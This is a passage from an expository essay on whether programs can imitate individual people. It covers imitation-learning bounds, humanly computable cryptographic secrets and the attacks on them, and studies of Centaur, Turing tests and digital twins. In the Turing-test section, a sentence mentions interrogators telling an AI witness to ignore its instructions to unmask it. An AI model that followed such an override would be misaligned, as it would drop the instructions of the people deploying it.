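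The online imitator of Cohen and colleagues has the fewest restrictions. It starts with a prior weight for each candidate model of the demonstrator and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it keeps the candidates whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all candidates ranked at least as high. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it. For example, if it keeps two candidates that give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and "no" is the only other action, the imitator chooses yes with probability 0.6, chooses no with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability of 0.3.

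Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator, A the number of possible actions and q_t the probability of asking at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected total of q_t³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Since the total is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true demonstrator stays among the leading candidates throughout, and in that case the imitator's distribution converges to the demonstrator's. A second result bounds the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator over the whole record, which is the opposite direction from log loss. This divergence penalises the imitator for doing things the demonstrator would almost never do, and it grows more slowly than the number of steps. As a result, an event that is extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator.

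The bound is far too large to be useful in practice. The toy example from Cohen and colleagues has 17 possible actions and 531,441 candidates, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. If all candidates start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the imitator asked about 490 times. If the candidates are computer programs and the true one is 1,000 bits long, w is roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound exceeds 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ because α has to be smaller than w. Cohen and colleagues describe this dependence on w as a weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

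If the demonstrator has a secret 128-bit key and the imitator considers one candidate for each possible key, the imitator would need the demonstrator's answers to about two questions. After that it would almost always answer perfectly, but it would have to update 2¹²⁸ weights. When the candidates are all programs that run in linear time, Cohen and colleagues claim that their imitator is computable, but not that it is efficient. No efficient imitator can preserve the guarantee in general, because one that learned to answer new questions would break the pseudorandom function. An efficient imitator could remain safe by asking whenever it couldn't predict the answer, but with this demonstrator it would never stop asking.

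The guarantee has other conditions that matter when imitating people. The true demonstrator has to be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. The results about whole records also require the environment and the demonstrator to react the same way to an action whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Friends who know that a program is writing some of the replies may react differently. The person also has to be available to answer questions, so the method can't imitate someone who has died.

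### Copying recorded behaviour

Behaviour cloning trains a model on recordings of a demonstrator, without asking the demonstrator questions. The model learns to predict each action from the situation, just as language models learn to predict text. Older analyses suggested that its errors could grow rapidly with the length of the task. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability 0.00001 per step in situations that the demonstrator encounters. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of a mistake is about 1%. But a single mistake could lead to situations that the demonstrator never encountered, where the model may keep making mistakes. The classical bound on the expected number of mistakes is the error rate times the square of the number of steps, which here is 10.

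Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this growth is avoidable with log loss. They measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum, over all possible records, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. It lies between 0 and 2, and the total variation distance is at most its square root. Suppose the learner chooses, from a class of N models that includes the demonstrator, the one with the lowest log loss on n independent records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the model and the demonstrator is then at most

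2 ln(N/δ) / n.

The length of the records doesn't appear in this bound. The bound also doesn't depend on how complicated the demonstrator's surroundings are, because the imitator only has to copy the actions.

Foster and colleagues translate closeness into performance by giving each complete record a score between 0 and R. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's expected score falls short by at most 8R ln(2N/δ)/n. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, as people appear to, the shortfall shrinks only like 1/√n, multiplied by a measure of how much the randomness affects the score. They prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in general. Longer tasks didn't make the imitators worse in their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The results for a small language-generation task were similar but more mixed.

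For the keyed pairs, the bound guarantees that the model with the lowest log loss is a close imitation, but no efficient learner can get the total variation distance noticeably below 1. There are N = 2¹²⁸ keys, so ln N is about 89. With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.01, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.019 and the total variation distance at most 0.14. These limits are for the model with the lowest log loss, and finding that model means finding the key. The log loss doesn't help with the search, because every wrong key has an infinite loss, and if we mix in some noise to keep the losses finite, nearly all wrong keys have about the same loss. Foster and colleagues count the records that the learner needs and leave open how it finds the best model.

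A large class of models can also make the bound uninformative. If it takes a million bits to pick out one model, ln N is about 693,000, and the bound requires about 140 million records to bring the squared distance down to 0.01. Someone who has 20 conversations a day would need 19,000 years to produce that many, even if each conversation counted as a record. Strictly speaking, a person's whole life is a single record, because records have to be independent and a person remembers earlier conversations.

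The optimisation is easy for some classes, such as the autoregressive linear models studied by Rohatgi, Block and colleagues in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). These models take a weighted sum of d known features of the text so far and the candidate symbol, and convert it into a probability. Their log loss has no misleading local optima, so following its gradient leads to the best weights. If the true source has exactly this form, and the weights and features are bounded, the learner runs in polynomial time and reaches a squared Hellinger distance of about d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

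Here the difficulty is that someone has to know, before learning starts, a list of features in which the person's behaviour is exactly linear. For the keyed demonstrators, no such list of polynomial length exists with weights and features of moderate size, because the gradient method would then learn all of these demonstrators, which the barrier rules out.

### When the person doesn't fit the model

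Real people won't fit any convenient class of models exactly, so it matters how well training works when the best model in the class is only close. Rohatgi and colleagues show that training with log loss can then produce a model much worse than the best one, and that the gap can grow with the length of the text.

Suppose a person writes messages of 1,000 symbols, and one message in 10,000 is in a foreign language. Model A is perfect on ordinary messages but gives each symbol of a foreign one a probability 1,000 times too low. Model B writes gibberish 30% of the time and otherwise matches the person exactly, on foreign messages as well as ordinary ones. Model A's total variation distance from the person is about 0.0001, and model B's is 0.3. But A's excess log loss is about 10 bits on each foreign symbol, or 10,000 bits on a foreign message, which averages 1 bit per message. B's is only −log₂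 0.7, or about 0.51 bits per message, so choosing the model with the lower log loss selects B. With messages of 100 symbols, A's average excess would be 0.1 bits, and the same rule would select A.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the loss in accuracy by an approximation factor. The learned model's squared Hellinger distance from the true source is at most this factor times that of the best model in the class, plus an error term that vanishes as the number of samples grows. For ordinary log loss, they prove a factor of about H × log W / δ, where H is the length of the text, W bounds the ratio of the true source's probability for any symbol to a model's, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Splitting the data, training several times and comparing the results removes the δ but leaves the factor of H. If the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001 for texts of 1,000 symbols, the bound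 allows the learned model a squared distance of 0.1 or more, and for texts of 10,000 symbols it allows almost any distance.

With unlimited computing time, the learner can avoid this growth and achieve a constant approximation factor. It compares every pair of models on each text using a score between −1 and 1 instead of adding up logarithms. A foreign message then counts for at most one point, however badly model A does on it, and A wins the comparison. But with K models, a direct implementation takes time proportional to K², which is infeasible for 2¹²⁸ keys.

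Changing how a learner scores one symbol at a time can't, in general, stop the approximation factor from growing with text length. Rohatgi and colleagues consider learners that build their model position by position, and even let them know the true source's distribution at each position up to the current one. For every text length H, there is a class on which each such learner has an approximation factor at least proportional to H for some source. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the resulting error is large. In their example, the best model's squared distance is 2^(−H), so for texts of 100 symbols, the error would be far too small to notice even if it were a hundred times larger.

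The linear models are easy to learn when the source fits them exactly. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that stays constant or grows only like a power of log H when the source does not fit. A factor such as H^0.1 might still be possible. For texts made of only two symbols, there is a polynomial-time algorithm whose factor is about H/K for any constant K, and its running time increases with K.

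A source that is only close to an easy class can therefore be hard to imitate as accurately as the best model in the class does. To guarantee near-exact imitation of a person on this basis, we would have to know that some model in the class is so close to the person that the error stays small even when multiplied by the message length H. For messages of 1,000 symbols and a final squared distance of 0.01, that model's squared distance from the person would have to be about 0.00001 or less, ignoring the other factors. In general, we can't confirm this from samples of the person's messages, for the same reason that we can't tell from samples how much of a model's remaining loss is true randomness.

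## People who deliberately behave in ways that resist learning

Anyone can deliberately base their behaviour on a secret that no efficient observer can work out from watching them. A person with a pencil, enough paper and patience can carry out any algorithm, so someone could memorise a 128-bit key and answer every question with the value of a pseudorandom function. Because a single answer might take hours, cryptographers have looked for secrets that people can use in their heads within a minute or two. Blum and Vempala (2020), in *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model*, ask whether a person can mentally compute a function whose values on new inputs stay unpredictable, even to an eavesdropper with a powerful computer who has seen its values on random inputs.

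The hardness theorems concern a secret that a person uses repeatedly in public, so that the public record eventually determines it but no feasible computation can extract it. Many secrets aren't like this. Suppose Anna memorises a random ten-digit code and never uses it where anyone can see. Her public record contains no information about the code, so even an observer with unlimited computing time couldn't find it. The code makes no difference to an imitator until she types it in public, and after that anyone who saw it can copy it.

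Some of the easier mental password schemes are secure only while an attacker has seen few of the user's passwords. Blum and Vempala proposed ways to compute a different password for each website, and Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2017), in *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, found that trained participants could compute an eight-character password for a new site in under 20 seconds. But Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Human Computable Passwords*, point out that these schemes' security guarantees begin to fail once an attacker has seen between one and six passwords.

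### A parity computed in the head

Hopper and Blum (2001), in *Secure Human Identification Protocols*, designed a login for someone who has no trusted device, such as a traveller who has lost her luggage. An eavesdropper may watch every login. The user and the computer share a secret set of k positions in an n-bit string. In each of m rounds, she looks at a random n-bit challenge and adds up the bits at the secret positions. She answers 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd, but with a fixed probability η she deliberately gives the wrong answer. The computer accepts her if at least a fraction 1 − η of her answers were right.

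Suppose the secret positions are 2, 5 and 7 in a string of eight bits. The first challenge is 01101001, which has 1, 1 and 0 at those positions. Their sum is even, so she answers 0. The second challenge is 10110010, which has 0, 0 and 1 there. Their sum is odd, so the right answer is 1, but she deliberately answers 0. An eavesdropper sees both strings and both answers but can't tell which answer was wrong.

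Each challenge and its answer form an example of parity with noise, so if that problem is hard, the eavesdropper can't find the secret or predict her answers without it. Hopper and Blum cite a proof that any algorithm that predicts the next answer noticeably better than chance can be used to recover the secret positions.

They suggest decimal digits for human users. The challenge is then a string of digits, the answer is the last digit of the sum, and a deliberate error is a random digit. A guesser gets at least six of seven answers right one time in 16 with bits, but only about six times in a million with digits.

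Hopper and Blum suggest, as one option, using 1,000 digits with 19 secret positions, which allows about 2¹³² possible secrets. If one answer in seven is a random digit, each answer carries at most 2.4 bits of information, so about 56 answers, or eight logins of seven rounds, could be enough to determine the secret. The best attack they knew takes about 2⁷⁸ steps. It lists the sets of positions about half the size of the secret, computes what each would contribute to the answers, and looks for two sets whose contributions add up to the observed answers in most rounds.

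Short human memory helps this attack. Hopper and Blum model the user as a machine with Q mental states that goes through the secret positions one at a time and finally gives one of d possible answers. The work needed to break any such scheme is at most about n to the power

k × (1 − log d / (2 log Q)).

A user who remembers only the running digit has Q = d = 10, so the exponent is k/2. If she could remember two digits and still answer with one, the exponent would be 3k/4, but each round would take more work.

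To test whether people could use the protocol, Hopper and Blum connected it to a Coke machine in their department and gave a free Coke to anyone who logged in. The challenges had 200 positions, 15 of them secret, and a login took seven rounds with an error rate of one in seven. In one week, 54 users made 195 attempts, of which 155 succeeded. A successful login took 166 seconds on average, or about 24 seconds per answer. Hopper and Blum say that roughly a tenth of the population could log in with their protocols within five minutes, and that a practical protocol should let nine people in ten log in within ten seconds.

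At the size used in the trial, the attack described above takes about 5.5 × 10¹³ steps, which a data centre could carry out. Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang (2010) later published a general attack that further lowers the security of several protocols of this kind. The trial therefore shows that some people can do the mental arithmetic, but not that they can do it with a secret large enough to resist a well-funded attacker.

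If the secret is large enough, an efficient imitator can do no better than tossing a coin for each binary answer. Over seven rounds with η = 1/7, its total variation distance from the user is about 0.71, and its excess log loss is about 2.9 bits. So if parity with noise is hard, any guarantee of near-exact imitation for all people, whatever they choose to do, fails for users of this protocol.

### Predictable errors and chosen questions

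The deliberate errors have to be random, and people are bad at producing randomness. The forum post *inaccessible finely tuned rng in humans* cites a study in which participants tried to produce 300 random digits from 1 to 9. The researchers predicted the next digit correctly 27% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blocki and colleagues warn that parity with noise could be easy to learn when a person supplies the noise.

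A user of the binary protocol may be tempted to make exactly one error in every seven rounds, because she then always passes. If she decided on each error independently at the same average rate, she would make two or more errors and fail about 26% of the time, even with perfect arithmetic. But an eavesdropper can add up the seven challenges bit by bit, modulo 2, and do the same with the seven answers. Since exactly one answer is wrong, the sum of the answers is always the opposite of the true parity of the summed challenge. The eavesdropper flips this sum to get a noise-free equation in the secret. If the secret has 200 positions, slightly more than 200 logins are almost always enough to find it by Gaussian elimination.

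The protocol also fails if an attacker can choose the challenges. Hopper and Blum describe an attacker who sends the same challenge several times and takes the majority answer, which is almost certainly the true parity. After doing this for about n different challenges, he can solve for the secret. The user's secret is the same every day, so he doesn't have to return her to an earlier state, as he would with most human behaviour. She could refuse to answer a repeated challenge, if she notices the repetition.

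Hopper and Blum's second protocol lets the user detect such interference. The secret is a list of pairs of positions in the challenge. The user adds up the smaller digit from each pair and answers with the last digit of the total, making no deliberate errors. Genuine challenges also have to satisfy a second secret of the same kind, so the user can recognise most fakes. But a login takes at least 576 additions, and Hopper and Blum concede that the protocol is unlikely to be practical. *Authenticating Pervasive Devices with Human Protocols* (Juels and Weis, 2005) adapts the original protocol for radio tags, which can make random errors more reliably than people can, and adds protection against attackers who query the tags.

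### Passwords computed from pictures

Blocki and colleagues avoid deliberate errors. Their user memorises a random digit for each of n pictures, which took Blocki about two hours for 100 pictures. To produce one digit of a password, the user looks at 14 pictures, ten of them in slots numbered 0 to 9. She adds the digits of two of the other four, and the last digit of the sum is the number of the slot to use. She then adds the digit of the picture in that slot to the digits of the remaining two, and the last digit of this total is the password digit.

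In their example, the first two pictures are lightning (digit 9) and a dog (digit 3). The sum is 12, so she uses slot 2, which contains a picture with the digit 7. She adds 7 to the remaining pictures' digits, 4 and 5, to get 16, and answers 6. With practice, Blocki took 7.5 seconds per answer, or 75 seconds for a ten-digit password. The pictures aren't secret, so the computer can store them for each account and display them at the next login.

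If the user just added the digits of known pictures, each answer would give an attacker a linear equation, and about 100 answers would reveal 100 digits. The slots prevent this because the attacker doesn't know which of the ten pictures she added. He could still collect challenges in which the same two pictures choose the slot. The slot number is then the same in all of them, so he can try all ten possibilities, and the right one makes every answer a linear equation. But with 100 pictures, a given ordered pair appears in those positions only about once in 9,900 challenges, so he would need about a million answers to get 100 equations.

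Blocki and colleagues conjecture that a polynomial-time attacker needs about n^1.5 answers to recover the mapping even approximately. They prove this for statistical algorithms, which can use only limited information about each example, and they treat Gaussian elimination separately. They also prove that anyone who can forge passwords noticeably better than by guessing can recover an approximation of the mapping, so an imitator can't avoid the difficulty by learning to answer without learning the mapping.

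Blocki and colleagues also attacked the scheme with a general-purpose constraint solver, which they ran for up to two and a half days on a desktop computer. With 26 pictures and 1,000 answers, the solver found the secret in ten minutes. With 50 pictures, it took seven hours given 10,000 answers and failed given 1,000. With 100 pictures, it failed even with 10,000. They also published instances for others to break, with a prize of $20 for each, and these were still unsolved when the paper's 2016 version appeared. This is weak evidence of security, since the solver wasn't designed for the problem and the prizes were small.

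The scheme doesn't produce a class that is hard to learn under the 1994 definition, which allows the learner any polynomial number of samples. Blocki and colleagues describe a statistical attack that recovers the mapping for n pictures from about n^1.5 answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 pictures, that is about 1,000 answers, or 100 ten-digit passwords. In principle, about 100 answers are enough to determine the mapping, so the attacker's limited computing power protects the user only while the attacker has somewhere between 100 and a few thousand answers.

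A person can answer only a limited number of challenges in a lifetime. Blocki and colleagues suggest a harder version that an attacker would need about n⁶ answers to break, which would protect someone who logs in a million times even if malware recorded every login. By their formula, this version takes at least 33 mental operations per answer instead of 9. Its security still depends on the computer displaying the correct challenges. An attacker who controls the computer and chooses the challenges might be able to extract the secret from a number of answers proportional to n.

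*The Complexity of Human Computation* (2017), an earlier version of the paper by Blum and Vempala, contains a candidate one-way function that a person could compute without pencil or paper. As with every other candidate, no one has proven that it is one-way.

### A sequence that people can play but not recite

A person can also have a secret that they can't put into words. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues used a computer game to teach people such a secret. They wanted a password that a guard could check but that nobody could force its owner to reveal.

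In the game, circles fall down six columns, and the player presses the matching key as each circle reaches the bottom. The speed adjusts so that players hit about 70% of the circles. Unknown to the player, most of the circles follow a repeating sequence of 30 keys. The sequence contains every ordered pair of different keys exactly once, so it has no unusually common keys or pairs that a player might notice. There are about 248 billion such sequences, so the secret has about 38 bits of entropy. Training takes 30 to 45 minutes and 3,780 circles. The test then includes the trained sequence and two unfamiliar ones.

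In the first experiment, 35 participants hit 79.2% of the circles in the trained sequence and 70.6% in other sequences. The difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 35 individually. The knowledge lasted, though the test was not reliable enough to identify everyone. After one week, 15 of 32 participants showed individually significant knowledge of the sequence. In another group, 49 of 80 did so after two weeks, on a test twice as long.

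Participants could barely recognise the sequence they had learned. On a scale of 0 to 10, they rated its familiarity 6.5 and that of unfamiliar sequences 5.15, and these ratings didn't correlate with performance in the game. One participant thought they had noticed two short repeating patterns. Barth, Stahl and Haider (2025), in *How Implicit Sequence Learning and Explicit Sequence Knowledge Are Expressed*, report that researchers agree that people can learn sequences without awareness. But *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* warns that conscious knowledge often contaminates tests of this kind.

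Bojinov and colleagues also tried to extract the secret by giving participants sequences that contained all the shortest informative fragments, which are three keys long. The participants showed no reliable knowledge of the fragments, so an attacker couldn't easily rebuild the sequence piece by piece.

An eavesdropper has a much easier task, as Bojinov and colleagues acknowledge. Each test shows the trained sequence and the same two decoys, and the player does better on the trained one. A test includes 180 circles from the trained sequence and 360 from the decoys, so the gap of 8.6 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.9 points. A program that recorded several tests could identify the sequence by counting hits. An imitator can therefore learn the secret from the player's behaviour with very little computation, even though she can't describe it.

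### When software has the key

Hopper and Blum's user works without aid because standard cryptographic protocols require computations far beyond most people. People who sign or encrypt their messages use software, and the secret key is usually stored on the device. If Anna writes an email and her mail program signs it with a key she has never seen, an imitator of Anna has to choose the words she would choose, while an imitator of Anna together with her device also has to produce the signature.

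If someone signs her messages with a secure digital signature scheme, an efficient imitator without the key can't forge her signatures. Its signed messages are therefore at a total variation distance of almost 1 from hers, even if it imitates her wording perfectly. If no feasible forger succeeds with probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an efficient predictor without the key has an average log loss of at least 100 bits per signature. Someone with the key can predict the signatures with no loss, provided that the software always gives the same signature to the same message.

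If Anna digitally signs her email, an imitator without her signing key therefore can't predict her complete written record almost exactly, but this has no bearing on how predictable Anna is. We can remove the difficulty by leaving the signatures out of the record or by giving the imitator a copy of the signing program with its key. A user of Hopper and Blum's protocol has the secret in her own memory, so we could still leave her answers out of the record, but we couldn't remove the difficulty by copying a file.

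If Anna publishes a hash before the text it was computed from, as in the sealed bid, even a copy of all her software doesn't help an imitator. The imitator would need her file containing the bid.

Encryption can make even Anna's ordinary words hard to predict. When she encrypts a message to a friend, an imitator can do the same using the friend's public key. But suppose the friend sends her an encrypted message asking whether they should meet at six or at eight, and she replies in public, "Eight." The encrypted question and Anna's public key are both on the public record, and together they determine what the friend asked, assuming decryption never fails, but no efficient observer can read the question. Someone who has watched Anna for years may know that she always prefers the later time and still be unable to predict her reply.

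Whether this counts as a failure to imitate Anna depends on what the imitator receives. Our definition of a person takes into account everything that person has seen. Anna saw the decrypted question on her screen, so under this definition the imitator receives it too and can easily predict "eight". A model trained only on her public record doesn't receive the decrypted question, and no amount of additional public text would let it read the encrypted one.

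Blocki and colleagues also sketch a signing program for someone whose computer works correctly but leaks everything stored on it. The program contains the signing key in scrambled form and signs a message only if the user correctly answers a picture challenge specific to that message. The design relies on a technique for hiding a program's inner workings and requires a trusted setup. If the design worked, an imitator with a complete copy of Anna's device still couldn't sign as her without the digits she had memorised.

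## Whether everyday human behaviour is hard to learn

Hardly anyone answers questions with a memorised cryptographic key. The hardness theorems therefore matter for ordinary people only if their talk and choices contain something that works like a key, even though nobody put it there on purpose. Judging whether they do requires looking at how people come to behave as they do and how well programs already predict them.

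### Why people might be easy to learn

People learn most of their skills using a feasible amount of computation. A child learns to speak within a few years, and her brain can't search through 2¹²⁸ possibilities in that time. If no efficient algorithm could learn a skill from her experience, she couldn't have learned it either. In his 2009 work on evolvability, Leslie Valiant made a similar argument about inherited abilities. He treated evolution as a restricted form of learning, in which mutations compete and only their average performance matters. Vitaly Feldman showed that evolution in this sense can learn only what certain statistical-query algorithms can learn. It can't learn large parities of random bits, because there are no small improvements for selection to act on.

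People also predict one another constantly and with little effort. Being predictable is usually an advantage, since others can cooperate more easily with someone whose behaviour they can anticipate. When people try to be unpredictable, they are bad at it, as the experiment with random digits showed.

Learning is also easier if people weigh considerations against each other. Suppose someone's yes-or-no decision is the majority vote of 101 equally important considerations, each randomly for or against. Any single consideration agrees with the decision about 54% of the time, so an observer who can see the considerations needs only a few thousand decisions to notice that it matters. If the decision were instead the parity of the same 101 considerations, the observer would learn nothing from counting how often each one agrees with it.

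Some real decisions look much more like the vote. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. One simple rule is to choose the product with more positive ratings, and another is to follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product. A weighted average of the two rules fitted people's choices as well as the 70-billion-parameter model described below did. This is one laboratory task with fewer than 100 participants, but it shows that a decision may need very little computation.

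Human behaviour is also noisy, and an imitator can reproduce the noise with its own coin tosses. But noise doesn't always make learning easier, as in the problem of learning parity with noise.

### Why people might be hard to learn

The argument from skill has a gap, because the brain learned from data that its observers don't have. A girl can learn a secret code in a minute if her sister explains it, but someone who only watches them use it may be unable to work it out in a lifetime. A learning brain receives lessons, sensations and feedback on its own attempts, while an observer receives only some of what the person later says and does. A behaviour that the brain could learn from the first kind of data may therefore not be learnable from the second. Valiant's argument has a similar limit, since it concerns what evolution can produce, and people can follow rules that evolution never selected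 for.

People also leave most of their deliberation out of what they say and write, often without meaning to. An utterance can be the last step of an hour's thought, and writers often state the result before the reasons or omit the work. As we saw with parity, a learner that sees the intermediate steps can easily learn what one that sees only prompts and answers probably can't. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) demonstrates part of this difficulty with transformers trained from scratch to predict the parity of 50 bits. When worked-out demonstrations were scarce in the training text, models trained only on next-token prediction failed on new examples.

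Nor does hardness seem to require elaborate machinery. In 2000 Oded Goldreich proposed a candidate one-way function in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. In one later version, the input is a secret string, each output comes with five publicly known positions in it, and the output is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄x₅ (modulo 2),

where x₁ to x₅ are the secret bits at those positions. If the five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the output is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is 1 modulo 2. The picture passwords of Blocki and colleagues rely on a similar idea, and the conjectured threshold is the same. No efficient algorithm is thought to find an n-bit secret from many fewer than n^1.5 outputs.

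A person whose answers each combined a handful of private memories in this way could be hard to predict even if observers knew which memories went into each answer, but only if the stock of memories were large. With n = 1,000, the threshold is about 32,000 answers. The speaker from our earlier example, who produces 1,500 utterances a day, would reach it in three weeks. She would need more than a lifetime only if n exceeded about 100,000.

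The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the mind combines what it knows. If each memory or motive shifts the probabilities a little by itself, statistical methods will detect its effect. If an answer depends on an exact combination of hidden facts, and knowing all but one is no help, those methods will fail. Most everyday choices seem to be of the first kind, but nobody has shown that all of them are, and near-exact imitation can be guaranteed only if all or nearly all are.

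### Predicting choices in experiments

Binz and colleagues' model, Centaur, is the broadest test so far of how well a program can predict people. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote every session as text. They then adapted the language model Llama 3.1 70B to this text, training it only on the words that recorded people's responses. They held back 10% of the participants for testing.

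On these new people, Centaur's log loss averaged about 0.63 bits per response (0.44 in the paper's natural-log units), compared with 0.84 for the unadapted Llama and 0.81 for specialised psychological models. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments unlike any in its training data. In one test with a new cover story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, its log loss was 0.74 bits and Llama's was 0.91.

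These results measure log loss directly, and in the demanding setting, since the model predicts each choice from what the person has actually done so far. But the excess loss is unknown because nobody knows the entropy of the choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical analysis, notes that a loss of zero would mean predicting every choice perfectly, and it uses a fitted psychological model as the nearest available stand-in for a human baseline. The measured loss still gives a weak guarantee about distance. Entropy can't be negative, so the excess loss is at most 0.44 in natural units, and by Pinsker's inequality the average total variation distance is at most about 0.47 per response. The true distance could be far smaller or close to that limit.

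Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate whole sessions, feeding its own choices back in. In a task of repeated choices between two options, it scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. In another task, it reproduced the mixture of learning strategies found in the human population. These comparisons test particular statistics, so they correspond to particular judges. They also compare populations. The training data identify a participant only by her choices within one experiment, and no participant appears in more than one experiment.

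Critics have asked whether Centaur understands the experiments or exploits patterns in people's sequences of choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the project leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. That matters for psychology, but a guarantee of imitation requires only the behaviour. Shortcuts matter more here because they may fail in new situations. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested for them by deleting parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, their models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When they also replaced what participants had seen and been told with generic words, the models did worse than chance. Choice sequences alone therefore can't explain the models' accuracy.

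Oh and Gobet also found an apparent ceiling on performance. They trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on the same data. Adapting a model reduced its loss by about 0.27 bits on average, but increasing the size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters within one family reduced it by only 0.03 more. With enough capacity in the adapted part, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur. For the largest model, successive doublings of the data reduced the loss by 0.023, 0.019, 0.013 and 0.012 bits. If the reductions kept shrinking by about a fifth each time, all later doublings together would lower the loss by less than 0.05 bits.

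The models showed no sign of a ceiling on eighteen experiments they had not trained on. The losses of eight comparable models spanned 0.35 bits, compared with 0.04 bits on the familiar experiments, and the larger models did better. Only three of the fourteen adapted models beat the best unadapted one.

Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate a "noise ceiling", the best prediction that the randomness of people's responses allows. For familiar experiments this is a reasonable working estimate, but it assumes that whatever the models can't predict is random. Participants whose choices depended on pseudorandom functions with private keys would produce the same flat curves, however large the models or the dataset became. Oh and Gobet also mention a less exotic possibility, that the data contain structure this training method can't extract.

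### Five-minute conversations

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used human judges instead of log loss. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

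GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of its games when instructed to act as an introverted young person who knows internet slang, and in 36% without that persona. Llama 3.1 405B passed in 56% with the same instructions, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 23%.

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so it passes by the usual standard, which requires only that they can't reliably pick out the human. A rate of 50% would indicate a closer match to human behaviour, because interrogators would choose the program half the time if its messages had exactly the same distribution as the human witnesses'. An observer who reversed every verdict would correctly identify GPT-4.5 in 73% of games. If eleven games were independent, an observer who reversed the majority verdict would be right about 95% of the time.

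The interrogators' verdicts distinguish the arrangement "person first, program second" from the reverse with an advantage of 0.46. We can get from one arrangement to the other by replacing one witness at a time, so at least one of the two replacements must account for at least half of that advantage. Although the interrogators misread the difference, their verdicts therefore imply that the total variation distance between the conversations of the two kinds of witness is at least about 0.23, apart from sampling error.

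This lower bound applies to one prompt and one group of interrogators. The true distance could be larger, because better judges could exist. In 61% of games, the interrogators used small talk. The few who wrote something strange, or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions, were right more often. Nobody in the experiment knew the witnesses personally, so the results don't show how hard it is to imitate a particular person.

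### Digital twins of individuals

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives information about one real person and answers questions as that person would. Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a later study of such twins, the model predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 0.83 times as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Adding survey answers raised this to 0.86, whereas a model given only demographic facts scored 0.74. In economic games the figure was 0.66.

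A ratio of 0.86 shows that a program predicts a good deal about people, but these ratios measure neither distance between distributions nor log loss. Suppose that someone answers yes to a question with probability 0.9, independently each time. She agrees with her earlier answer 82% of the time. A perfect imitator also agrees with her 82% of the time, so its ratio is 1. A program that always says yes agrees with her 90% of the time, so its ratio is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10, although its total variation distance from her is 0.1.

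Columbia University researchers built a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, from more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), the dataset's basic LLM digital twins were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the participants' own consistency. The participants' earlier answers therefore predicted their later ones with about 82% accuracy, so the twins' errors weren't all due to randomness in people's answers. But the twins didn't have the participants' earlier answers to the same questions, so the gap doesn't show that more computation would have helped.

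Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the same people new questions in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. They scored each answer as one minus the distance between the twin's response and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale. On average the twins scored 0.748, a model with only demographic facts 0.746, a model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The differences are small partly because answers can score well without any knowledge of the person. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, always choosing the middle would score 0.75.

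Personal information appears more useful when measured by the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which averaged 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographic facts and 0.08 with no personal data. But even the highest correlation is low. If answers followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that the twin's response carried about 0.03 bits of information about the person's.

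The twins' average answers also differed from people's by about 0.35 standard deviations. For two bell curves of equal width, that is a total variation distance of about 0.14 on a single answer, even ignoring whose answer it is. Anyone can detect this difference by comparing averages, without knowing any secret.

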